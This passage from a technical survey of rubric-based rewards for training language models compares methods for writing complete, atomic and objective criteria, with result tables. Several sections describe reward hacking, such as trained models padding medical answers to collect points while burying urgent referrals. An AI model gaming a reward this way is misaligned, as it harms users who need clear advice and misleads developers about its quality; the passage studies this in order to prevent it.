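| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Human-written rubrics scored higher than model-written ones, by 61.0 to 58.8 on the everyday prompts and 39.2 to 37.1 on the expert problems. Part of this gap could exist because people also wrote the rubrics used to produce these scores. But the gaps are larger in the win rates, which don't use a rubric, at 9.4 and 5.4 points. The instructions for o3-mini allowed only weights from 1 to 10, so its rubrics could not subtract points for errors, which may explain some of the difference. On the everyday prompts, the model-written rubrics scored the same as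 the 1-to-10 rating.

OnlineRubrics improved on human rubrics alone on every measure. Its largest gain on a public benchmark was on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4 to 55.0 with the previous policy as control. (The paper's text credits this figure to the other variant, which reached 54.0.) Training on human rubrics raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but lowered the length-controlled one by 0.2, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. OnlineRubrics beat human rubrics by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the length-controlled win rate, a real gain but much smaller than the 8.6 points on the plain one.

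The comparison with criteria written from single answers is the best test of whether pairs matter, since the same extractor wrote both sets. On the held-out rubrics, the two approaches score nearly the same, and the single-answer version has a higher expert win rate than one of the two OnlineRubrics variants. Pairs do better on the public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with single-answer criteria scored 33.6, lower than before training, while the OnlineRubrics variants scored 37.6 and 38.1. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so the gain over human rubrics is three or four questions, and the tables give no error margins.

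Adding criteria does not always help. The universal requirements lowered the rubric score on everyday prompts from 61.0 to 59.4, but improved results on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Some of the criteria the extractor writes also break the principles of atomicity, objectivity and self-containment that the paper lists for its human rubrics. For the glyoxal prompt, one new criterion gives 5 points for a pathway that is mechanistically plausible, rests on established principles, justifies each step clearly and separates well-established reactions from speculative ones. The judge has to apply at least four tests at once and needs to know a good deal of organic chemistry to do so. Another criterion requires a "concise and focused" answer, although the appendix's instructions for rubric writing give "Response is too verbose" as an example of what to avoid. The extractor's prompt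 only instructs it to imitate the style of the existing criteria.

Broad wording helps coverage because one sweeping criterion can cover many specific ones that nobody wrote. But Proposition 1 assumes accurate verdicts, and a judge is more likely to be wrong about "plausible" than about "turns milky". So the experiments show that extending a rubric can help training, but not that the benefit comes from a more complete list of well-made criteria. When Rezaei and colleagues clustered the changes to their rubrics, they found mostly general virtues, such as transparency and practicality. A cluster for holistic evaluation and resistance to gaming accounted for 7.7% of the changes.

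### Criteria that stop telling answers apart

A rubric can also develop gaps without anyone removing a criterion. As the policy improves, more of its answers satisfy the same criteria, and a criterion that every answer in a group satisfies has no effect on the advantages. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, recorded when all eight scripts in a group first received full credit on each initial criterion. The share of criteria that had reached this point grew throughout training, and grew faster in the later stages.

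Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubrics* that the opposite problem occurs at the start of training, when a weak policy fails nearly every criterion and all its answers score equally low. They train a rubric generator alongside the policy and reward it for criteria that spread the answers' scores apart. Because this reward alone would favor arbitrary distinctions, they also reward the generator when its rubric resembles one prepared in advance and when revising answers to satisfy its rubric improves their scores on the prepared one. They report better results than with fixed rubrics or earlier dynamic methods. They criticize those earlier methods, including OnlineRubrics, for relying on powerful outside models, but their own system also uses one, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge.

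### Why gaps at the top cost the most

In Proposition 1, a missing point counts the same whether it would separate two poor answers or two excellent ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that separating excellent answers matters far more.

The analysis starts from the usual training objective, which is to raise the reward while penalizing drift from the starting model. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0. The trained model therefore produces almost nothing but highly rewarded answers, so mistakes in scoring the others hardly matter.

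Theorem 1 makes this exact under some simplifying assumptions. Measure the true quality of an answer by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose that the reward misjudges quality by shuffling these ranks according to some function $f$, so that an answer of quality $q$ gets the reward $f(q)$ and the rewards are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. The amount of drift then depends only on $\beta$, and the expected true quality after training is

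$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad \text{where } p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

In this formula, $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive reward $u$, and $p(u)$ is their weight in the average. This weight grows exponentially with the reward.

With $\beta = 0.1$ again, a perfect reward lifts the average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. The result is still 0.90 if the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, but it drops to 0.60 if the reward does this to the better half. Zhang and colleagues plot many such cases and find that a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result once training has moved the model a moderate distance.

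The theorem assumes that $f$ depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. This rules out the common case where a judge overrates an answer because it is long or praises itself. The assumptions also rule out ties between answers of different quality, which an incomplete rubric produces. The theorem is best read as an argument about where errors do the most harm, since it doesn't cover how a rubric's errors arise.

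### New criteria from two strong answers

A rubric can cover every request in the prompt and still give all the strong answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues use such ties to find what the rubric is missing. They give GPT-4.1 the prompt, the current rubric and two good answers, and ask it to improve the rubric to distinguish between them. The model may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. In the iterative version, they score a pool of answers with the new rubric, use the top two as the next pair, and repeat.

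The paper's worked example is the diagnosis of cavernous sinus thrombosis. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. After the comparison, GPT-4.1 produced the 27-point version, on which the answers scored 25 and 22. Two of the three points separating them come from a new criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which any doctor would recognize as important. The third comes from noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. The paper seems to print the answers in shortened form, and the printed version of the winning answer doesn't mention other cranial nerves, so a reader can't check whether it earned that point.

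Unlike OnlineRubrics, this method takes its answers from models stronger than the policy being trained, so it can find merits that the policy has never shown. It does this before training begins, so the rubric stays fixed during training.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics refined in different ways. Their "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, their "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their "diverse" answers from sixteen leading models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size:

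| Training | Everyday prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Initial rubrics, from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
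| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Scores rise steadily in every column from the initial rubrics to the most refined ones, by 5.4 to 12.7 points. Without refinement, rubrics did worse than simple imitation on everyday prompts and in medicine. The evidence for diversity is weaker than for repeatedly comparing great answers. Diversity added 3.0 points in medicine but only 0.4 to 1.0 elsewhere, which is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a win rate near 35% on 1,000 test prompts.

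Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, treating its preferences as the truth so that only the refinement method would vary. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. Benchmarks with expert-written rubrics provide an outside check, and the gains on them are smaller. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones, and the score on the finance part of *PRBench* rose from 0.269 to 0.302. In longer runs, models trained on initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Models trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer before declining.

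Zhang and colleagues also checked directly whether refined rubrics rank strong answers better. They took pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B as the strong group and pairs from the untrained base model as the weak group, and counted how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1:

| Rubric | Strong answers | Weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
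| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy on strong answers rose from 40.3% to 47.9% with the full method, about twice the gain on weak answers. These figures look worse than guessing because ties count as wrong, which also makes them hard to interpret. If refinement had only broken ties at random in 15% of the pairs, accuracy would have risen by about the same 7.6 points. The training results suggest that the new distinctions are informative, but this table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from fewer ties. The rubrics without diverse answers scored higher here, at 49.2%, although they did slightly worse in training.

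The quality of the answers being compared also affects which gaps a rubric writer finds. In the medical rubrics, comparing merely good answers led more often to new penalties and prohibitions, while comparing great answers led more often to finer sub-criteria and stricter standards of evidence. The differences are modest, mostly around 55 to 45, but they suggest that a writer who wants to cover both merits and errors should look at weak answers as well as strong ones.

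### Looking for gaps on purpose

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, make this search systematic. Their pipeline drafts five rubrics for a prompt and picks the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds useful criteria from the rejected drafts and runs three separate checks, one for each way of being incomplete:

- For missed requests, a language model breaks the prompt into individual requirements and marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered.
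- For missed errors, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer that sees only the task and one of these answers lists its defects.
- For missed merits, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric. A reviewer that has not seen the rubric lists what a high-quality answer would still need.

Anything relevant that the rubric doesn't already cover becomes a new criterion. The last check, which a person can do by hand, is to look for an answer that meets every criterion but would still disappoint a knowledgeable reader. If there is one, the rubric has a gap. A policy does roughly the same thing during training, but with thousands of attempts.

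A final stage removes criteria that weaker models satisfy clearly more often than stronger ones, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Tkachenko and colleagues report that the finished rubrics agree with expert-written ones 9% better than those of the best competing method. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on them did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Both figures are for the whole pipeline, so they don't measure how much each check contributes.

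Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using the smallest sufficient set of criteria, because each one costs money to judge and adds some noise. They advise leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass. This is sound advice for comparing finished models, but a policy changes during training. At the start, each of its answers may be in a single language, so a criterion for consistent language would contribute nothing. If the policy later begins to switch languages midway through answers, a problem Rezaei and colleagues had to warn their extractor about, a static rubric without that criterion can't penalize it.

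## Atomic: one test per criterion, and the dispute over how far to split

A criterion is atomic when it tests one thing. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule for GPT-4.1 with a criterion that breaks it by requiring an answer to name George Washington as the first U.S. president and say that he served two terms. They split it into two criteria, one for each fact. They suggest looking for the word "and", since most criteria that use it to combine tests can be split.

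Two papers from 2026 dispute how finely to split criteria. One argues that splitting too finely gives points to wrong answers, and the other argues that adding up many small verdicts trains a model to neglect the criterion that matters.

### What the judge does with a bundled criterion

Suppose the three positive lines of the carbon dioxide rubric were a single criterion worth 12 points: "The answer bubbles the gas through limewater, says that it turns milky and attributes this to calcium carbonate." Rezaei and colleagues instruct their judge to mark a criterion with several parts as not present if the answer misses any part. An answer with the first two facts but not the third would therefore score 0, the same as an answer with none of them. With three separate criteria, it would earn 10 of the 12 points. Their prompt for writing rubrics also has a rule against criteria that allow no partial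 credit. For example, a criterion that asks for three named Nobel Prize winners should be split into three criteria with one name each.

The judge's prompt makes an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", because their items are only illustrations. One criterion in the prompt concerns the unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects of iron supplements, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", and an answer that mentions only cramps satisfies it. Without this exception, the judge would apply the human-written rubrics far more harshly than their writers intended. Ten of the twenty criteria in the glyoxal rubric contain "such as".

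The exception can also make a criterion looser than its writer intended. Under this prompt, "describes the limewater test, including the color change" doesn't require the answer to mention the color change. If the color change matters, it needs its own criterion.

Joining parts of a criterion with "or" has the opposite effect on scores from joining them with "and". *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) uses this to measure bundling in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. It splits a criterion worth $P$ points into $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ each, and has the same judge mark the same answers before and after the split. Splitting an "and" criterion should raise scores because answers can get partial credit, while splitting an "or" criterion should lower them because an answer that satisfies one of three alternatives drops from $P$ points to $P/3$. If the judge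 only became more lenient between rounds, both kinds of score would rise, so the opposite predictions help rule out that explanation. The predictions reverse for penalties.

A list of acceptable alternatives is therefore a single requirement, and a writer should leave it whole.

Automatic checks can miss criteria that bundle several tests, or even favor them. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, rubrics with merged criteria had 3.9 fewer criteria on average but scored higher on an automatic measure of relevance, with an effect size of 1.50. This may be because a merged criterion touches on more of the prompt.

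### A wrong test that earns half marks

The answer "Bubble the gas through limewater, which turns red" satisfies the first line of the carbon dioxide rubric and fails the second. It earns 5 points, the same as an answer that describes the bubbling but doesn't say what to look for. But a reader who follows this incorrect test will watch for red, see white, and may conclude that there is no carbon dioxide.

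A writer can fix this by merging the two criteria or by adding a penalty for a wrong result:

| Answer | Two criteria, 5 points each | One criterion, 10 points | Two criteria and a 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble through limewater, which turns milky | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bubble through limewater, no result given | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bubble through limewater, which turns red | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the criteria removes the points for the false test, but also the partial credit for the incomplete one. The penalty separates all three answers, if the writer thinks to include it. That is easy here, because one penalty for any result other than milky or cloudy covers every wrong color.

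If the false test replaces the limewater-only answer in the earlier group of four, its advantage with two separate criteria is +0.05, so the training update makes it slightly more likely. With either remedy, its advantage is −0.61, so the update makes it less likely.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule for such cases in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, published in June. They work at Surge AI, which supplies expert-written training data. They say that applying atomicity literally degrades the reward, and recommend "maximum viable atomicity" instead, which means splitting only down to the smallest meaningful unit. Splitting further can steer training toward answers that are "confidently wrong in superficially similar ways". By this rule the bubbling and the milkiness would probably stay together, since neither is a usable test without the other. But if a criterion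 is too broad for the judge to grade reliably, they break it into concrete parts.

Maximum viable atomicity is a sensible idea, but the paper doesn't test it separately. Mehta and colleagues wrote their criteria under this rule and three others, which concern the user's intent, checks against the judge, and difficulty. They never compare their rubrics with a more finely split version, and they leave isolating which decisions matter to future work, so their training gains can't be credited to this rule in particular.

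Without explicit weights, splitting a requirement also increases its influence on the reward. In their instruction-following experiment, every criterion counts equally and the reward is the fraction that the answer satisfies, so a requirement split into three criteria has three times the influence of one left whole.

### How cheap criteria can make up for a missed decision

Maximum viable atomicity changes where one criterion ends and the next begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) blames the next step, where the training program adds up the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had already conceded that a weighted average isn't the best way to combine verdicts, and left the alternatives to later work.

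When the reward is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for any criterion it misses by satisfying others. Recognizing that a patient needs emergency care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, though the first takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't reliably do and the second is very easy. Maximizing the total doesn't favor the harder criterion. The researchers call this compensation and consider it a form of reward hacking. They note that their argument is about the objective and doesn't prove what the training algorithm will do.

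Before training, they checked what the reward encouraged by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 100. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

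The training runs used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, with a separate policy for each of medicine, science, writing and dialogue. Each run had 300 steps of GRPO, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and was repeated with three random seeds. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, gave the verdicts during training, and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the finished models.

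The medical models received two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One such criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear.

Training the 4B model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model produced 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which rules out a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Two judges compared whole medical answers without a rubric. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred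 the untrained model in 65.7% and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in 93.6%.

### Two to five broad criteria instead of thirty

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, regroups each rubric's criteria once before training starts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the prompt and its atomic criteria, usually 20 to 30, and assigns each criterion to exactly one of two to five "dimensions". In medicine these follow the stages of handling a case, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go.

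The model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the answer on the whole dimension regardless of what else it contains. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per paragraph.

Each dimension inherits the combined weight of its criteria, with penalties counted as positive. Leaving aside the failure clauses, the reward is

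$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k d_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad \text{where } W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i| \ \text{ and } \ d_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies a positive criterion or avoids a penalized error. The verdict on the dimension, $d_k$, is a product, so a single failure reduces it to zero.

This changes how much reward the policy gains from satisfying each criterion. If the criteria hold independently, expected reward rises with the probability of satisfying one of them at a rate equal to the dimension's share of the weight times the probability that all the others in the dimension hold. For example, in a dimension with four criteria and a quarter of the weight, the rate is about 0.03 (0.25 × 0.5³) if the policy satisfies each of the other three half the time, and about 0.18 (0.25 × 0.9³) if it satisfies each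 of them nine times in ten. The policy therefore gains more reward by completing a nearly finished dimension than by satisfying some of the criteria in several.

One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
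| Examinations and tests to expect | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

The example also shows the method's weaknesses. Because weights add up, the list of possible causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency. The dimensions are also summed by weight, so an answer that fails the emergency dimension can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that ProRubric reduces the number of units that can compensate for one another but still allows compensation.

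An answer also fails the emergency dimension if it doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sends the patient straight to the hospital can lose all 59 points for that omission, which is a known problem with bundled criteria.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers trained several variants to find out what caused the fall in appropriateness. These are the medical results for the 4B model, averaged over three seeds:

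| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of atomic criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
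| Original checklist, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost, which leaves it 17.3 points below the untrained model. The two judges that compared whole answers gave opposite results on whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 33.1% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%.

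Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria barely helped. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

The variant with one overall score is the most informative about atomicity. The judge read the original checklist of atomic criteria and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and the trained model did as well as ProRubric. This is evidence against scoring each criterion alone and adding up the verdicts, but much weaker evidence against writing atomic criteria. The researchers also don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better, since partial credit within each dimension worked about as well.

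Another experiment suggests that missing criteria also lowered appropriateness. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every original checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did from grouping the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes a similar decline to rubrics that leave out important ways to fail, and this result fits that explanation. The added criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so some improvement is unsurprising. But adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, which suggests that the missing criteria and the weighted sum both lowered the score.

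Fine-tuning on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, is simpler than ProRubric and did better in medicine. It brought appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Outside medicine, fine-tuning also beat ProRubric on Arena-Hard, but it lowered the 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

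The size of the collapse depends on the judge. Scores fell by 8.2 points under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more credible here because it comes from a different family and agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure).

The effect also varied by subject. On four general criteria applied to every subject, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Many medical criteria check only whether an answer mentions something, which a policy can satisfy easily. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Appropriateness fell in science because of correct but unrequested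 material, which the rubrics also rewarded.

Across seven benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 46.9 with the 4B model, against 45.6 for the weighted sum, and 52.2 with the 8B model, against 50.4. It trailed on ResearchQA, where a long list of separate criteria suits the task because a good answer has to cover many points.

### What separate verdicts are good for

The main advantage of atomic criteria is that they allow partial credit. Mehta and colleagues point out that an answer that satisfies 28 of 30 criteria should earn a higher reward than one that satisfies 15. On their benchmark, the best of eighteen models satisfied every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks, and two models never did. If only complete success were rewarded, most of these answers would get the same failing score. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that partial credit matters most early in training, when nearly every answer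 is imperfect and the policy needs to learn which ones are closer to meeting all the criteria.

The ProRubric experiments support this. When the researchers merged the whole checklist into one dimension, all eight answers received identical rewards in about two-thirds of the groups, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

Separate verdicts also help a developer find out what went wrong. Mehta and colleagues describe models working as agents in CoreCraft, a simulated company. A search for "Vortex Labs" returns nothing because the system stores the name as "VortexLabs", and the less adaptable models accept the empty result. A criterion for each step shows whether the model gave up on the search, skipped a step or made up a customer number, all of which would look the same in a single overall verdict.

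Narrow questions are also easier to judge. Shan and Shao cite Check-Eval, a method that breaks an evaluation into yes-or-no items, as evidence that splitting makes judges more reliable. Bundling several requirements into one criterion magnifies mistakes. Suppose an answer contains four required facts, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of overlooking each. With four equal criteria, the answer loses 5% of its points on average, but with one bundled criterion, it loses all of them about 19% of the time. *Rubric-Grounded RL* adds that independent errors average out over many criteria.

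Bundling did less well on ProRubric's science tasks, where grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten dimensions. The researchers think putting several demanding criteria in one block overloads the judge.

### When two facts belong in one criterion

Rezaei and colleagues put two facts in one criterion only when no reasonable answer would contain one without the other. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses a similar standard in its rubrics for interactive web pages. Each atomic criterion has "one independently failing condition", and the paper splits criteria only down to behavior a user can observe, so event names and styling details don't get separate criteria.

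Both standards would split the limewater test, because an answer can describe the bubbling correctly and get the result wrong. A writer also has to ask whether each fact is worth anything when the other is wrong:

1. Could a reasonable answer get one fact right without the other? If not, write one criterion.
2. If an answer gets one fact right and the other wrong, is the correct fact still worth its points? Check this in both directions. If it is, write two criteria.
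3. If it isn't, would the correct fact still be useful if the answer left the other out? If so, write two criteria and add a penalty for the wrong version. Otherwise, write one.

The George Washington example passes the second step because a reader who learns that he was the first president, but is wrongly told that he served three terms, still knows one true thing. The two facts therefore get separate criteria. The limewater test fails the second step but passes the third, because an answer that omits the result still names the right reagent, so the test needs two criteria and a penalty. A dose and its unit belong in one criterion because the pair fails both steps: "take 5" is useless without a unit, and dangerous if the answer says "grams" instead of "milligrams".

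After splitting a criterion, the writer should divide its points according to what each part is worth. For the patient in the car accident, going to the hospital and not eating or drinking should be separate criteria, with most of the points for going to the hospital.

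## Objective and self-contained: leaving the judge little to decide or recall

Once a criterion tests one thing, its wording determines how much the judge has to contribute. An objective criterion leaves the judge nothing to decide by taste, and a self-contained criterion leaves it nothing to recall. A criterion can meet either demand without the other, as these examples for the carbon dioxide question show:

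| Criterion | Objective | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| The answer says that the limewater turns milky. | Yes | Yes |
| The answer gives the correct result of the limewater test. | Yes | No |
| The answer has a friendly tone. | No | Yes |
| The answer explains the chemistry in suitable depth. | No | No |

Requiring an answer to give "the correct result" of a chemical test is objective, because chemists would agree on whether it does. But the criterion isn't self-contained, and a judge that misremembers the test would reach the wrong verdict. A criterion requiring a friendly tone can be judged without knowing any chemistry, but it isn't objective because two readers could disagree about the tone.

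If a criterion is not self-contained, adding the missing fact fixes it. Making a subjective criterion objective usually means replacing it with a test of something else, because no fact can settle a matter of taste.

### Countable substitutes

Rezaei and colleagues warn against the criterion "Response is too verbose", which leaves the judge to decide how many words are too many. "The response is less than 500 words" would be objective, because any person or program that counts correctly reaches the same verdict.

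But a verbose answer uses more words than it needs, whatever its length. The limewater test takes about two sentences to describe, so a 450-word answer is badly padded, yet it passes the 500-word limit. A 600-word treatment plan fails even if every word is necessary. The limit also gives the policy no reason to shorten the 450-word answer, since every length below 500 earns the same points. Because a rubric belongs to a single prompt, its writer can reduce these problems by choosing a limit that suits the prompt, perhaps 80 words for the limewater question.

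IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, consists entirely of checks that a program can run. They cover 25 types of instruction, such as word counts, forbidden characters and formatting rules. Mehta and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model could pass by writing nonsense, as long as it avoided commas and the letter "c". This weakness matters more in training than in testing, because a reward made only of such checks gives the model no credit for making sense.

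Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a paper from Amazon and Georgia Tech, included this kind of training as a baseline. They started with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters that had already learned from example answers, and trained it with several different rewards:

| Training reward | IFEval | MultiChallenge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
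| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 40.2 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Constraints that a program can check | 89.4 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 80.4 | 44.5 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten prompts (QUBRIC) | 82.3 | 44.5 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training on checkable constraints raised the IFEval score by 5.4 points but lowered the Arena-Hard scores by 7.2 and 9.1. It also raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, by 5.2, so it taught more than formatting. Training on QUBRIC's rubrics slightly lowered the IFEval score and greatly raised the Arena-Hard scores. The two methods also used different versions of the prompts, so objectivity alone does not explain the difference in results.

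Under QUBRIC's "non-hackability" rule, a criterion should test substance, not a formatting feature that stands in for it. None of the five principles rules out such substitutes. For example, a word limit can be atomic, objective and self-contained but still measure the wrong thing.

### What the user meant

A criterion can also match the wording of the prompt exactly and miss what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish and, in the same message, fluently summarizes an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. The criterion "The answer teaches at least ten Spanish words" would be easy to verify, but it would train the model to ignore evidence of how much Spanish the user already knows.

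Their rule for such cases is "intent over literalism". Before writing any criteria, the rubric writer reads several models' answers to the prompt and restates what the user wants and why. The writer then bases the criteria on this restatement. For the Spanish learner, the restatement might be that they read well and want to discuss economics as an educated native speaker would. A criterion could then require the answer to explain at least one specialist term, such as *inflación subyacente* (core inflation).

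That criterion is as objective as the one about ten words, so a rubric can account for the user's intent without becoming vaguer. The writer interprets the request once, before training, so the judge doesn't have to do it for every answer. But if the writer misreads the user, the mistake affects every verdict. This learner, for example, might have wanted grammar corrections.

### Keeping subjective criteria and labeling them

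Some qualities have no good countable substitute. The Saudi dialect benchmark that Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues published in August 2026 keeps criteria for these qualities and labels them. One field records whether a criterion has a clear right answer or requires judgment, as when a scorer decides whether the phrasing sounds natural. Another records whether an answer must state a point outright or may imply it. People rather than models give the verdicts, and they must justify each one by citing specific content in the answer.

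Their results suggest how much a purely objective rubric would miss. The scorers recorded 466 errors in 124 answers. Only 11.2% were invented facts. The largest category, at 37.3%, was "ambiguous framing", which includes the wrong level of formality and misleading emphasis. For example, a model might explain a Saudi idiom accurately and in perfect Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, but lose the tone of the original.

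Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues also say that ambiguous framing depends more on the scorer's judgment than any other category does. They have not yet published figures for agreement between scorers, so some of these errors may reflect one person's taste. They do not report separate scores for objective and subjective criteria.

Mehta and colleagues use the same two labels in their training data, and criteria of both kinds count equally in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, and the share of criteria it satisfied on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its scores also rose on two outside benchmarks, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. Subjective criteria evidently did not prevent the model from learning. It is unknown whether they helped, because the results come from a single run and the researchers did not train a version without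 subjective criteria.

Labels that mark criteria as objective or subjective are most useful when a developer treats the two kinds differently. A developer could measure the judge's agreement with people separately for each kind, since a single average can hide the fact that a judge is reliable about facts but close to guessing about tone. The developer could also send the subjective criteria to a stronger judge or give them less weight.

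### Putting the answer in the criterion

For factual criteria, Mehta and colleagues recommend including the answer key, so that the judge verifies a fact instead of recalling it. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, publish two pairs that show the difference:

| Depends on the judge's memory | Includes the answer |
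|---|---|
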